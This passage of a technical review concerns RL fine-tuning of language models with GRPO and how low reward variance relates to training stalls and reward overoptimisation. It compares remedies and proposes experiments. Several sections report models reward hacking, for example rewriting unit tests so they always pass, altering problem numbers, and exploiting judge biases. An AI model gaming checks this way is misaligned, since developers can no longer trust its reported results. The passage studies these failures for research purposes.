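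Real verifiers make systematic errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies the wrong programs that existing test suites accept, and predicts before training on which tasks a suite will reward them. Finding such errors during training is harder. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even a complete training record may not be enough to determine the policy's true accuracy, because a wrong answer that the verifier accepts earns the same reward as a right one.

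### From hand-written rewards to reward models

The strongest evidence that dividing by the reward spread can turn stalled training into harmful training comes from hand-written shaping terms, which researchers designed partly to expose the problem. Learned reward models differ from these terms in ways that could make the effect more common or less severe.

The problem could be more common with learned rewards because their scores almost never tie. Even a prompt whose answers are all equally bad produces a full-sized update, and filters that remove prompts with identical scores will not catch it. On the other hand, a length penalty pushes in the same direction on every prompt, while many of a reward model's errors probably differ between prompts and partly cancel out. The errors that matter are the consistent ones, such as a general preference for long answers or saturated images.

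The most direct evidence for text comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts with a learned reward model, once with the division and once without. A GPT-4o judge compared the results with a standard set of answers while correcting for length:

| Version | Win rate | Win rate in creative writing (another benchmark) | Distinct answers per prompt |
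|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without the division | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |

Removing the division improved all three measures, which fits Li and colleagues' argument that dividing amplifies noise when scores are close together. Removing it made little difference on maths problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards. The version with the division was still much better than the untrained model, so the division seems to have reduced the gain from training. The results don't show true reward rising and then falling. There was only one trained model for each version.

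Because GRPO computes every advantage from the group's average and standard deviation, an error in one output's score can distort the advantages of the others. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-GRPO*, give the example of a group of eight in which one output wrongly gets a positive score and the rest get zero. Each of the other seven then gets an advantage of −0.38, whether the wrong score is 0.01 or 100. Reducing the weight of the suspicious output afterwards does not correct the other seven advantages. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) makes the same basic criticism, that dividing by the standard deviation takes no account of how reliable each score is.

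Tian and colleagues therefore compare two scores for each output and give less weight to outputs whose scores disagree, before calculating the group's average and spread. In a medical reasoning task where a language model graded answers against a list of criteria, this raised the score given by an independent judge from 0.27 to 0.32 and narrowed the gap between the training score and the independent one from 0.29 to 0.23. But the method changes several parts of GRPO at once, so the improvement is only weak evidence about the effect of the division alone.

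The division can also be useful with a learned reward model. In Razin and colleagues' Pythia experiment, shrinking the scores 1,000-fold slowed training. GRPO would have cancelled that shrinking, and because the reward model ranked every output correctly, the larger updates would have favoured better outputs. Whether stretching small differences helps or harms depends on whether they reflect real differences in quality.

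## Whether a remedy for one failure helps with the other

The effects of remedies can help show whether the two failures are one problem or two. If both have a single cause, removing it should relieve both. If they are opposite ends of one scale, every remedy for one should worsen the other. If they are separate, a remedy can also fix one without affecting the other. A single shared remedy would prove little, because one remedy can treat separate problems, as aspirin relieves headaches and helps prevent heart attacks.

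A remedy for stalls that changes the scores of outputs the policy already writes can raise only the proxy variance, while one that gets the policy to write different outputs can also raise the true variance.

### Stretching the scores

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, changed the scores. Their method takes a group of outputs, sorted from the highest reward $r_1$ to the lowest $r_n$, and looks for new rewards $z_i$ that solve

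$$\max_z\ \sum_i p_i z_i^2\quad\text{with}\quad z_1\ge\dots\ge z_n,\quad m\le z_i\le M,\quad \sum_i p_i z_i=\sum_i p_i r_i$$

Here $m$ and $M$ are the lowest and highest possible rewards, and $p_i$ is each output's probability under the starting policy, rescaled to sum to one within the group. Because the average is fixed, maximising the average square also maximises the variance. Yang and colleagues prove that the solution has at most three distinct values. The top outputs get $M$, the bottom ones get $m$, and any others share one value in between.

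Suppose four equally probable outputs score 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their new rewards are 1, 1, 0.06 and 0, and the standard deviation rises from 0.011 to 0.485. The gap between the second and third outputs grows from 0.01 to 0.94, while the gap between the first and second disappears. If all four had scored exactly 0.5, two would get 1 and two would get 0, depending only on how the software sorted them. If all four had scored 0, they would stay at 0 because the method keeps the average fixed, so it cannot help when every answer fails a checker.

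Yang and colleagues trained a Pythia model with GRPO against two public reward models and used ArmoRM as the true reward. For both reward models, the average true reward across four runs rose faster with the stretched scores than without them over one pass through the prompts.

The larger variance probably does not explain the faster training, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes the average squared advantage 1 with or without stretching. A likelier cause is that stretching changes the relative sizes of the advantages. In the example, ordinary GRPO gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and the stretched version gives 1.00, 1.00, −0.94 and −1.06. The updates are the same size, but the stretched version treats the best two outputs alike.

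Yang and colleagues did not test for overoptimisation, and they leave noise in the reward to later work. One training pass may also be too short to reveal overoptimisation, since the less accurate reward models in Razin and colleagues' Pythia experiment lost their lead only with longer training. Using three reward levels could either reduce overoptimisation or worsen it. They limit the advantage of an output with an absurdly high score, but they can also turn a tiny mistaken gap into the largest possible.

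### Getting the policy to write different outputs

*P2O* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the prompts instead. After each pass through the training set, the method collects the maths problems that the policy solved at most once in six attempts. A language model reads some of the failed attempts and proposes instructions to add to the problem, and the method keeps those that raise the success rate. On the next pass, the policy attempts the hard problems with these instructions. The update then treats each solution as a reply to the original problem, so that the policy learns to solve it without the instructions.

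One problem was to find the radius of the smallest sphere that holds four spheres of radius 1. The policy put three spheres on a plane with the fourth on top and answered $1+\sqrt2$. When instructed to consider regular polyhedra, it placed the centres at the corners of a tetrahedron and got the right answer, $1+\sqrt6/2$. The instruction also gave the ratio needed to find the distance from the tetrahedron's centre to its corners, so it was as much a hint as a strategy.

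Lu and colleagues tested whether the instructions restored a training signal on 559 problems that the policy had failed in all six attempts. Adding the instructions raised the success rate from 0 to 14% and produced at least one success on 202 of the problems. They report a new reward variance of 0.1205, but this is the variance of all the outputs pooled together (0.1401 × 0.8599), so it includes differences between problems, which GRPO cannot use. The average variance within a problem can be at most about 0.09, which is still far above the original zero.

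The instructions also led to a better policy. Trained on 5,000 problems from the DeepMath collection, Qwen3-4B averaged 63.0% on six maths benchmarks, against 54.9% for GRPO with the same total number of sampled outputs. But more successes during training did not always mean more learning. In a version of the method without one of its safeguards, the policy solved more held-out hard problems with instructions from a stronger model, Kimi-K2, than with its own (24.4% against 16.2% on average), but the resulting policy did worse on the benchmarks (57.9% against 64.2%). Lu and colleagues suggest that the stronger model's instructions elicited reasoning too unlike the policy's own for it to learn from.

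In *RC-GRPO*, Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied agents that call software tools over several turns. Like Aphale and Liu, they argue that a supervised warm start can leave a policy's attempts too similar for GRPO to compare. They therefore fine-tuned the policy on both successful and failed attempts, each labelled with a marker for high or low reward. During GRPO, they gave each attempt in a group one of the two markers at random, and at test time they always used the high-reward marker.

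If a share $q$ of the attempts get the high marker, and the markers' success rates differ by at least $\epsilon$, the average variance within a group of $G$ is at least

$$\frac{G-1}{G}\,q(1-q)\,\epsilon^2$$

For groups of eight with equal numbers of each marker, and success rates of 60% with one marker and 20% with the other, this guarantees a variance of 0.035. On a task where the policy fails with either marker, $\epsilon$ is zero, so the guaranteed variance is also zero.

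On a benchmark of multi-turn tool calls, Qwen2.5-7B reached 48.75% with ordinary fine-tuning and GRPO, 73.75% with markers in fine-tuning only, and 85.00% with markers in both stages. Most of the gain came from adding markers to fine-tuning. For a Llama model, adding markers to GRPO raised accuracy from 46.25% to 48.75%. The published percentages fit a test set of 80 tasks, so the difference is two tasks. The markers also changed the training signal less than the theory might suggest. Late in training, the average gap between the largest and smallest advantage in a group was 3.58 with markers and 3.46 without.

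A strong model learns little from familiar data when every answer in a group is right. In *Too Correct to Learn*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sampled half of each group normally. For the other half, they sampled the opening normally, then drew each token uniformly at random from the policy's few most likely candidates. These answers are sometimes wrong on problems the policy normally solves. If the normal half always succeeds and the other half succeeds 75% of the time, the group's reward variance is 0.11 instead of zero.

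Liang and colleagues also suggest that the contrast between two kinds of solution provides a training signal even when every answer is right, but it can't under GRPO, because the advantage is zero when all the answers get the same reward.

After training on MATH with this method, Qwen3-4B scored 41.7% on the 2025 AIME, a harder mathematics competition, against 26.6% with ordinary GRPO. Its solutions also grew from the roughly 1,200 tokens typical of GRPO to a peak of more than 1,800. Before this training, the model already scored 42.1% in its built-in long-reasoning mode, so the method may have brought out an existing ability rather than taught a new one.

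These methods raise the variance of the true reward as well as the proxy reward, because some of the sampled outputs are right and others are wrong. The gradient theorem doesn't cover them, because it concerns outputs sampled from the policy's usual distribution and these methods sample from a slightly different one. But all three papers used right-or-wrong checks, and none measured overoptimisation.

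Lu and colleagues argue that their instructions did not simply leak answers. They used feedback from fewer than 300 problems to shape the instructions, and new instructions also had to help on held-out problems. Their argument does not establish what would happen with a learned reward model. Searching for prompts that raise the reward model's score also optimises against it, and could find prompts that elicit exploits. Sampling unlikely tokens could similarly lead the policy to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data.

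### The KL penalty and ensembles

The KL penalty limits how much more likely any output can become, whether it is an exploit or a rare good answer. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy under the penalty solves it only 2.2% of the time. An equally rare exploit with the same reward would also reach 2.2%.

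Ackermann and colleagues measured both sides of this on GSM8K. They trained two Qwen2.5 models either with a program that checked the answer and its format or with a small language model as judge. The judge saw the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5, but policies learned to fool it with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. The final accuracies were:

| Reward and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
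|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty kept the larger policy from collapsing when the judge supplied the reward, but it lowered the smaller policy's result by 8 percentage points when the program did. The single-scale view predicts this trade-off, although slower learning from a reliable reward is not quite the same as stalling on low-variance prompts.

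An ensemble trains several reward models and combines their scores, usually by taking the average or the lowest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) report in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that this reduces overoptimisation. When the reward models disagree about an output, at least some of them are probably misjudging it. Combining scores does not remove errors that all the models share, such as a preference for long answers.

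The argument about stalls here is theoretical. On the earlier prompt, true reward has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the error has one of 0.2. If each model's error is independent, averaging five models cuts the proxy variance from 0.05 to 0.018 by removing only error. The share of proxy variance that reflects true quality rises from 20% to 56%, while the covariance between the true and proxy rewards stays the same. Averaging should therefore neither fix a stall nor cause one, even though it lowers the proxy variance. Taking the lowest score is riskier, because the reward models may also disagree about a rare good answer, and the policy would then get less reward for writing it.

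### Flat at the start and flat at the end

The last column of the table shows gradient regularisation, which subtracts from the training objective a penalty proportional to the squared length of the gradient. It steers the policy towards flat regions, where small changes to the parameters hardly change the proxy reward. This looks counterproductive, since Razin and colleagues found that flatness stops a policy from learning.

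The two findings concern flatness at different points in training. Low reward variance makes the landscape flat where training starts, so training stalls. Gradient regularisation affects where training ends, favouring a broad maximum, where flatness is desirable, over a narrow one.

Ackermann and colleagues distrust spikes in the proxy reward, where two similar outputs get very different rewards. If true quality changes only gradually between similar outputs, part of that difference must be error. They prove that the reward model's excess error is at least proportional to how often the policy produces such pairs. The full argument assumes continuous outputs with Gaussian noise, which text does not have. In maths, changing a single digit can also make a right answer wrong, so true quality need not change gradually.

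In a summarisation run with Pythia-1B, researchers reset the KL penalty's reference to the current policy at regular intervals. After each reset, the gradient grew sharply while the proxy reward rose fast. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's outputs.

The resets are also evidence against the single-scale view. In theory, the best policy after $i$ rounds is the same as with a fixed reference and a penalty $i$ times weaker. No fixed penalty matched the resets, though a weaker one should have if only the permitted distance mattered. Resets raised Pythia-1B's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, but made little difference to the largest Qwen model tested (82.5% versus 82.0%).

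A gradient penalty does little for a policy that is already stalled. In the example with a good and a bad output, take the gap between their logits as the only parameter, and subtract $\gamma/2$ times the squared gradient from the objective. The gradient then becomes

$$p(1-p)\,\big[1-\gamma\,p(1-p)(1-2p)\big]$$

At $p=0.001$, the bracketed term is close to 1 for any moderate $\gamma$, so the stall lasts about as long as before. If $\gamma$ is above about 10.4, the penalty creates a new stall, because the bracketed term reaches zero before the policy has improved much. With $\gamma=20$, a policy that starts with a low success rate stops improving when that rate reaches about 6%.

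The evidence that the gradient penalty helps against overoptimisation is much stronger. Besides the results with the judge, Ackermann and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano provided the preferences for the reward model and also the final verdicts. The win rate was 44.2% without a penalty, 52.8% with the KL penalty and 59.2% with the gradient penalty.

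The gradient-penalty experiments came closest to measuring a stall on MATH, where test questions were grouped by how often the model answered similar questions correctly before training. On the hardest group, accuracy without a penalty rose from 11.7% to 15.2% after 250 steps, then slipped to 14.3% after 1,000. With the gradient penalty, it rose to 15.4% and then to 16.2%. The benefit is small, and because both runs improved at first, it suggests that the penalty protected earlier gains rather than restarted learning in a stalled policy.

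Ackermann and colleagues warn that a maximum of the reward can be flat and still be wrong, although they know of no reward with this defect. The flawed verifiers that Egashira and colleagues tested look like examples. Once nearly every approximate answer earned the full reward, there was almost no gradient left to penalise. Penalising the gradient therefore cannot restart stalled training, and a developer who monitored only the gradient would not notice the problem.

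### Reward errors that relieve a stall

A wrong reward can itself be a remedy. Shang and colleagues classify reward errors by what they do to true reward during training with ordinary policy gradient:

| Error | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy can end up writing the bad output |
| A common bad output gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy can stall on it |
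| An output's wrong score is below the policy's starting average | Benign, unless the output is the best one: the policy moves away from it |
| A very improbable output gets a wrong score | Benign for a limited time: it has little weight in the gradient |
| A common mediocre output gets a low score | Can be beneficial: the policy avoids a stall |

The last row follows because plain policy gradient gives little weight to rare outputs. A mediocre but better-than-average output gains probability faster than the best one if it is much more common, even though its advantage is smaller. As it takes over, the best output becomes less likely. By the time the bad outputs have almost gone, the mediocre one has nearly all the probability, and the reward variance has collapsed.

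In one demonstration, the best output earned a reward of 1, the mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. With these correct rewards, the policy moved to the mediocre output and stayed there for a long time. When the researchers incorrectly lowered the mediocre output's reward to −1, the policy went straight to the best one. The delay grew as they made the best output less likely at the start, and they saw similar trends when they estimated the gradients from samples.

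If $p_0$ is the best output's starting probability, Shang and colleagues prove that training takes at least a constant multiple of $p_0^{-14/13}$ with the correct reward and at most a constant multiple of $p_0^{-1}$ with the wrong one. The gap between these times grows without limit as $p_0$ shrinks, but the guaranteed ratio grows slowly, rising only about threefold when $p_0$ is made a million times smaller. The actual delay can be much longer than this guarantee. With a single bad output, an approximate solution of the same equations gives a time proportional to $p_0^{-2}$ for the correct reward. A tenfold drop in $p_0$ then makes training about 100 times longer with the correct reward but only ten times longer with the wrong one.

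This remedy keeps the variance from collapsing later but, unlike stretching the scores, does not raise it at the start. It does not cause overoptimisation in this setting, because the best output still has the highest score.

The benefit depends on how the outputs are related, because outputs in a real network share parameters and training on one changes the probability of others. If the best and mediocre outputs pull the parameters in opposing directions, the stall is worse and can be permanent. If they are very similar, learning the mediocre output also makes the best one more likely, and rewarding the mediocre one may be necessary to reach the best one.

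In Shang and colleagues' experiments with two constraints, withholding partial credit helped in some cases, but in similar ones the policy learned both constraints quickly with partial credit and failed without it. If fully correct answers are almost absent at the start, withholding partial credit makes the rewards in nearly every group uniform, so it replaces one stall with another. Shang and colleagues cite work in which a policy did better by starting with partial credit and switching to the stricter reward later.

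They also tried to use their classification to choose between reward models. Their version of the accuracy measure does not penalise a wrong ranking if every rejected output scores below the average for the policy's own outputs, since the policy is unlikely to move towards any of them. They trained each of four small language models three times with each of 13 reward models, and used ArmoRM as the true reward.

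The new measure usually predicted gains in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to improbable outputs did not consistently help. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the gains much less well than accuracy on the training prompts. A classification that holds for individual errors in a simple model is therefore still a poor guide to choosing a reward model. Shang and colleagues suggest that rankings contain too little information about the true reward, and that benchmarks often lack the prompts and outputs that matter.

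### The remedies compared

Only the KL penalty behaved as if the two failures were opposite ends of one scale. Gradient regularisation helped whether the reward came from a reliable checker or from a judge that the policy could fool, so weaker optimisation is not the only protection against overoptimisation. It should do little for prompts with vanishing gradients, but no test started from such prompts. Removing GRPO's division ended the harmful pressure on Wang's stalled agent but did not restore progress. These results favour two problems over one, but only weakly, because most researchers tested their remedy against only one of the failures.

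| Remedy | Variance it raises | Effect on stalling | Effect on overoptimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretching the scores | Proxy only | True reward rose faster; no help if all outputs get the lowest score | Yang and colleagues did not measure it |
| Adding instructions to hard prompts | True and proxy | Up to 36% of the groups that had failed completely regained a signal | Lu and colleagues did not measure it; they argue against leaked answers |
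| Markers for high and low reward | True and proxy | Higher accuracy, mostly from the fine-tuning stage | Zhong and colleagues did not measure it |
| Sampling likely tokens evenly | True and proxy | Higher accuracy after training on mostly solved problems | Liang and colleagues did not measure it |
| KL penalty | Neither | Not measured directly; slower learning from a reliable checker in one of two models | Prevented a collapse with a judge that the policy could fool |
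| Reward-model ensemble | Neither; averaging lowers proxy variance | Prediction only: no change from averaging, possibly worse with the lowest score | Coste and colleagues report a reduction |
| Gradient regularisation | Neither directly | Not measured directly; small gain on hard questions | Large reduction, but no protection from flat, wrong optima |
| Low score for a mediocre output | Neither at first; prevents a later collapse of both | Can free a trapped policy or, if good answers are very rare, cause a new stall | None in the theorem, where the best output keeps the top score |

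## When overoptimisation begins, and which experiments would decide

The timing of the two failures could also link them. Early in training, a policy's honest answers vary widely in quality, and selecting on the proxy reward mostly favours the better ones. Once the honest answers are all about equally good, only errors in the proxy are left to select on. On this hypothesis, overoptimisation begins when honest outputs stop differing in true reward, and the same low variance causes both failures.

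### How cheating begins in Countdown-Code

Testing the hypothesis requires the true reward at every step. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment that provides it exactly. A model must combine all the given numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. It works on two files, one for the solution and one for the tests. The proxy reward is 1 if the tests pass, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. The model can cheat by changing the numbers or the target, or by rewriting the tests so that they always pass. The researchers trained with GRPO on 4,000 problems, with the proxy reward and a basic formatting reward, and used the true reward only for monitoring.

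Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The researchers then took models that had not learned to cheat and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which involved cheating. During subsequent reinforcement learning, cheating rates reached 80% to 90% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B but stayed near zero in Llama-3.1-8B.

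In the two models that cheated without fine-tuning, cheating began as true reward levelled off, as the hypothesis predicts. But in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, cheating began as true reward dropped, which is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis because these models gave up correct solutions that they could still write.

A plateau in true reward is not enough to make a model start cheating. In a control run, Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating solutions from the fine-tuning data of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its true reward levelled off at about 0.78, but cheating stayed near zero throughout. They also fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% cheated. The models with 5% were the slowest to start cheating, so the onset depends partly on how likely the policy was to cheat initially.

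We also can't infer much about variance within prompts from the average true reward. An average of 0.5 could mean that the policy solves every problem half the time, which gives the highest possible variance, 0.25. It could also mean that the policy always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, which gives zero variance. The hypothesis fits only the second case.

### Why coincidence in time does not show cause

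Suppose a policy either attempts a problem honestly, succeeding with probability $q$, or uses a trick that always passes the tests. If training tilts the policy between these two strategies, then

$$\frac{d}{ds}\log\frac{P_{\text{trick}}}{P_{\text{honest}}}=1-q$$

Suppose the policy starts with one trick for every 10,000 honest attempts, and $q$ climbs steadily from 10% to 60% over the first ten units of $s$ and then stops. The trick makes up 6% of attempts when honest progress stops, and half of them at about $s=17$. The log-odds of the trick grow by 0.65 per unit of $s$ before the plateau and by only 0.40 after it. On a graph, cheating would still seem to take off because honest progress had ended, since the trick was too rare to notice while it was spreading earlier.

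In this example, where the success rate of honest attempts levels off matters more than the fact that it does. If it levelled off at 95% instead of 60%, the odds of the trick would from then on grow only an eighth as fast.

Real training runs also show signs of a hidden build-up. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) scored how far a model had internalised the proxy reward over the course of training. On average, the score crossed its threshold near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained cheating began.

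The onset of overoptimisation also depends on the loophole. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) found that models exploited a direct hint within a few training steps and took longer when the hint required more steps of reasoning, although they all ended with similar rewards.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately added an error to the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B with scores from a language model acting as judge, and added 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. The policy exploited the feature in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation generally started earlier when the feature had been more strongly associated with good answers during the first 60 steps (rank correlation −0.83, based on only six points). It therefore seems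 to have spread while the policy was still learning to give better answers, rather than afterwards.

The coincidence follows partly from how cheating is defined. Countdown-Code counts an output as cheating only if its true reward is 0, so every cheat that replaces a correct answer lowers the average true reward.

### Tasks with no honest solution

On some tasks, no honest output can earn any reward, so honest outputs cannot differ in reward. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks by changing unit tests to contradict the written instructions, so any program that passes must have cheated. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks from real software projects but on only 2.9% of short programming problems altered in the same way. On another version of the short problems, stricter instructions cut its cheating from 92% to 1%. Honest outputs earned nothing in any of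 these conditions, so their lack of variation cannot explain the differences. However, the benchmark tested finished models, whose behaviour reflects earlier training on other tasks.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used GRPO to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 tasks of this kind, which were coding problems with incorrect tests. The model's instructions described the possible cheats. Some runs ended with a cheating rate of about 100%, while others never learned to cheat. This is good evidence that a lack of honest reward can lead to either failure. The policy could earn reward only by cheating, so it stalled if it did not learn to cheat. In the runs that did cheat, the updates almost stopped once every output in a group succeeded.

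*BAITBENCH* (2026) is a counterexample to the idea that cheating is most common where honest work is futile. It tested agents on machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts. Judges found cheating in 82.5% of cases where the same entities appeared in the training and test data, but in only 16.3% where the data contained no signal to learn. The shortcuts differed between tasks, though, and some may have been harder to find or less tempting.

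Difficulty has a more consistent effect. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave five models three puzzles at five levels of difficulty, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Most of the models cheated more as the puzzles got harder. But Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that more models tended to try to cheat on coding tasks with a larger spread of rewards, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

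*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) comes closest to a causal test during training. Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on programming problems and let them rewrite the function that tested their code. Both models first rewrote the tests but included cases that their own code failed. After about ten steps they turned to honest solutions, and at around step 25 they returned to cheating, this time with tests that always passed. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for both models.

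To find out why the models returned to cheating, Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. Each step produced 256 outputs, and lowering the limit from 50 correct solutions to 10 made both models return to cheating sooner. With easier problems and no limit, Phi-4-mini never returned to cheating, but Llama, which solved fewer problems, still did.

This is strong evidence that a policy starts cheating sooner when honest solutions rarely earn reward, but weaker evidence about the effect of variance. The limit removes part of the push towards honest solutions without changing how much the policy's current outputs differ in true reward. Changing the difficulty affects both the push and the variance, because when a policy already solves few of the problems, fewer successes also lower the variance.

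### A design that separates the causes

A decisive experiment would vary the suspected causes independently. The tasks could be short pieces of writing with ten requirements that a program can check. The true reward of an honest output would be the share of requirements it meets, from 0 to 1. The experiment would then have four factors:

1. The spread of true reward within prompts. One version keeps the original scores, and the other squeezes them into the range from 0.45 to 0.55 without changing their order.
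2. The size of the exploitable error. Any output containing a certain phrase has a true reward of 0 by definition, but the proxy gives it 0, 0.6 or 1.1. For all other outputs, the proxy equals the true reward.
3. Group standardisation, on or off.
4. The optimiser, either best-of-n or policy gradient.

Because standardisation applies only to policy gradient, there are 18 combinations. Twelve need training, and running each with five random seeds makes 60 runs. The other six need only a large set of sampled outputs.

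Every training run should also include the same set of ordinary prompts. If a batch contained only low-spread prompts, Adam would enlarge their small gradients and hide much of the effect of removing standardisation. The ordinary prompts would also show whether a trick learned on low-spread prompts carries over to others.

Researchers should compare the runs at equal KL divergence, since a faster method could otherwise look more harmful just because it had moved the policy further. A policy that cannot reach the chosen divergence has stalled, which is also a result. When comparing policy gradient with best-of-n, researchers should also compare them at equal proxy gain, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves the policy much further in KL divergence for the same change in reward.

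At regular intervals, the researchers would sample new outputs for each prompt and calculate the true variance, the proxy variance and the covariance between the two rewards. A sample of 256 outputs has only a 23% chance of including a trick that occurs once in 1,000 outputs, so the researchers should also calculate the phrase's probability directly from the model.

Graded rewards are essential for this record. In a pass-or-fail environment such as Countdown-Code, let a share $c$ of outputs be correct and a share $k$ be cheats, all of which pass the tests. The covariance is then

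$$\mathrm{Cov}(r,\hat r)=c\,(1-c-k)$$

The covariance here can never be negative, so by the covariance identity the true reward should never fall. It did fall in real training, probably because a network can learn one way of cheating that works on every problem, while each honest solution works on only one. With graded rewards, a bad output can outscore a good one, so the covariance can give warning of a decline.

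### What each reading predicts

The three readings differ in what they expect when the spread of true reward is low and the proxy has an exploitable error:

| Reading | Best-of-n | Policy gradient without standardisation | Policy gradient with standardisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One problem | Earlier decline | Earlier decline | Earlier decline |
| Two problems | Smaller gains only | Slow learning only | Slow learning only |
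| Linked through the estimator | Smaller gains only | Slow learning only | Earlier decline |

"Earlier" means at a lower KL divergence than on prompts with the original spread. The estimator is the formula that turns a group's rewards into an update.

The one-problem reading would fail if low spread did not make the decline start earlier under at least one of the three methods. The two-problem reading would fail if low spread made the decline start earlier under any of them, especially without standardisation. The estimator reading would fail if removing standardisation made no difference at equal KL divergence, or if best-of-n showed the same early decline. No decline is expected under any of the readings when the trick earns 0, so a decline there would suggest a fault in the experiment.

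Simple arithmetic gives part of the answer for best-of-n. Suppose honest scores are spread evenly over their range and one output in 1,000 contains the trick. If the trick earns 1.1, true reward peaks at $n=31$ with the original spread and at about $n=13$ with the low one. Best-of-n picks the trick equally often in both cases, but with the original spread, better honest outputs make up for the losses for longer. The difference in peaks is therefore weaker evidence for the one-problem reading than it looks.

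If the trick earns 0.6, low spread does promote it, because with low spread the trick outscores every honest output, whereas with the original spread 40% of honest outputs outscore it. Researchers should therefore record how often the trick occurs as well as when true reward starts to fall. The designer's choice of error can favour either the one-problem or the two-problem reading, so a second round should use a learned reward model, whose errors nobody has chosen by hand.

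The smaller error matters most for the estimator reading, because standardisation amplifies it. In a group of eight outputs whose rewards differ little, if one output uses a trick, its advantage is about 0.09 without standardisation and about 2 with it.

### Confounds and the parts already run

Squeezing the scores keeps the prompts and the initial outputs the same, so neither difficulty nor output length can explain an early difference. But it creates only one kind of low variance. The other kind, in which good outputs are rare, usually comes with harder prompts, and difficulty can encourage cheating through a separate mechanism. *Breaking Bad* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity that grows stronger as a model's reported failures accumulate. In one test, weakening this pattern cut the cheating rate from 97% to 39% without any change to the reward. An experiment that compares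 prompts with rare good outputs to other prompts should therefore match them by difficulty as far as possible.

Length could become a confound later if the policy starts writing shorter or longer outputs. Researchers should leave out length bonuses, use a trick that hardly changes output length, and check whether the results hold among outputs of similar length.

Reward scale can reverse the apparent effect of standardisation. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that process images and text with a reward of 5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. A judge model classified 48% to 53% of outputs as reward hacking after GRPO, but 67% to 68% after RLOO, which does not standardise. The large reward gap could explain why this result appears to contradict the estimator reading. If one output in a group of eight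 uses the phrase, the standard deviation is about 2, so GRPO halves the differences between rewards. With a reward gap of 0.06 instead of 6, it would enlarge them about 50-fold. Standardisation can therefore shrink a large reward error and amplify a small one, which is another reason to test errors of more than one size.

Researchers have already run parts of this experiment separately. The Pythia-2.8B experiment compared rewards with different proxy variances, and Yu's filtering experiment compared GRPO with and without the division. Wang and colleagues controlled the proxy error by adding a known bias to the judge. Khalifa and colleagues varied the policy's exposure to cheating before reinforcement learning. None varied the spread of true reward while holding the other factors fixed.

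An easier first step would be to reanalyse the *SimHack* data, which are planned for release. They cover 325 GRPO runs on programming problems, with each output labelled as correct, cheating or neither. Cheating began earlier when easy problems came first than under many other orderings, possibly because correct solutions were rarer among the hard problems left until later. Researchers could use the labels to estimate the true variance on each prompt and check whether cheating spreads faster once that variance has fallen. The estimates would be approximate, because the cheating label includes some programs that work but come with a deliberately weak test. The data also cannot separate low variance from difficulty, or show what would happen with best-of-n.
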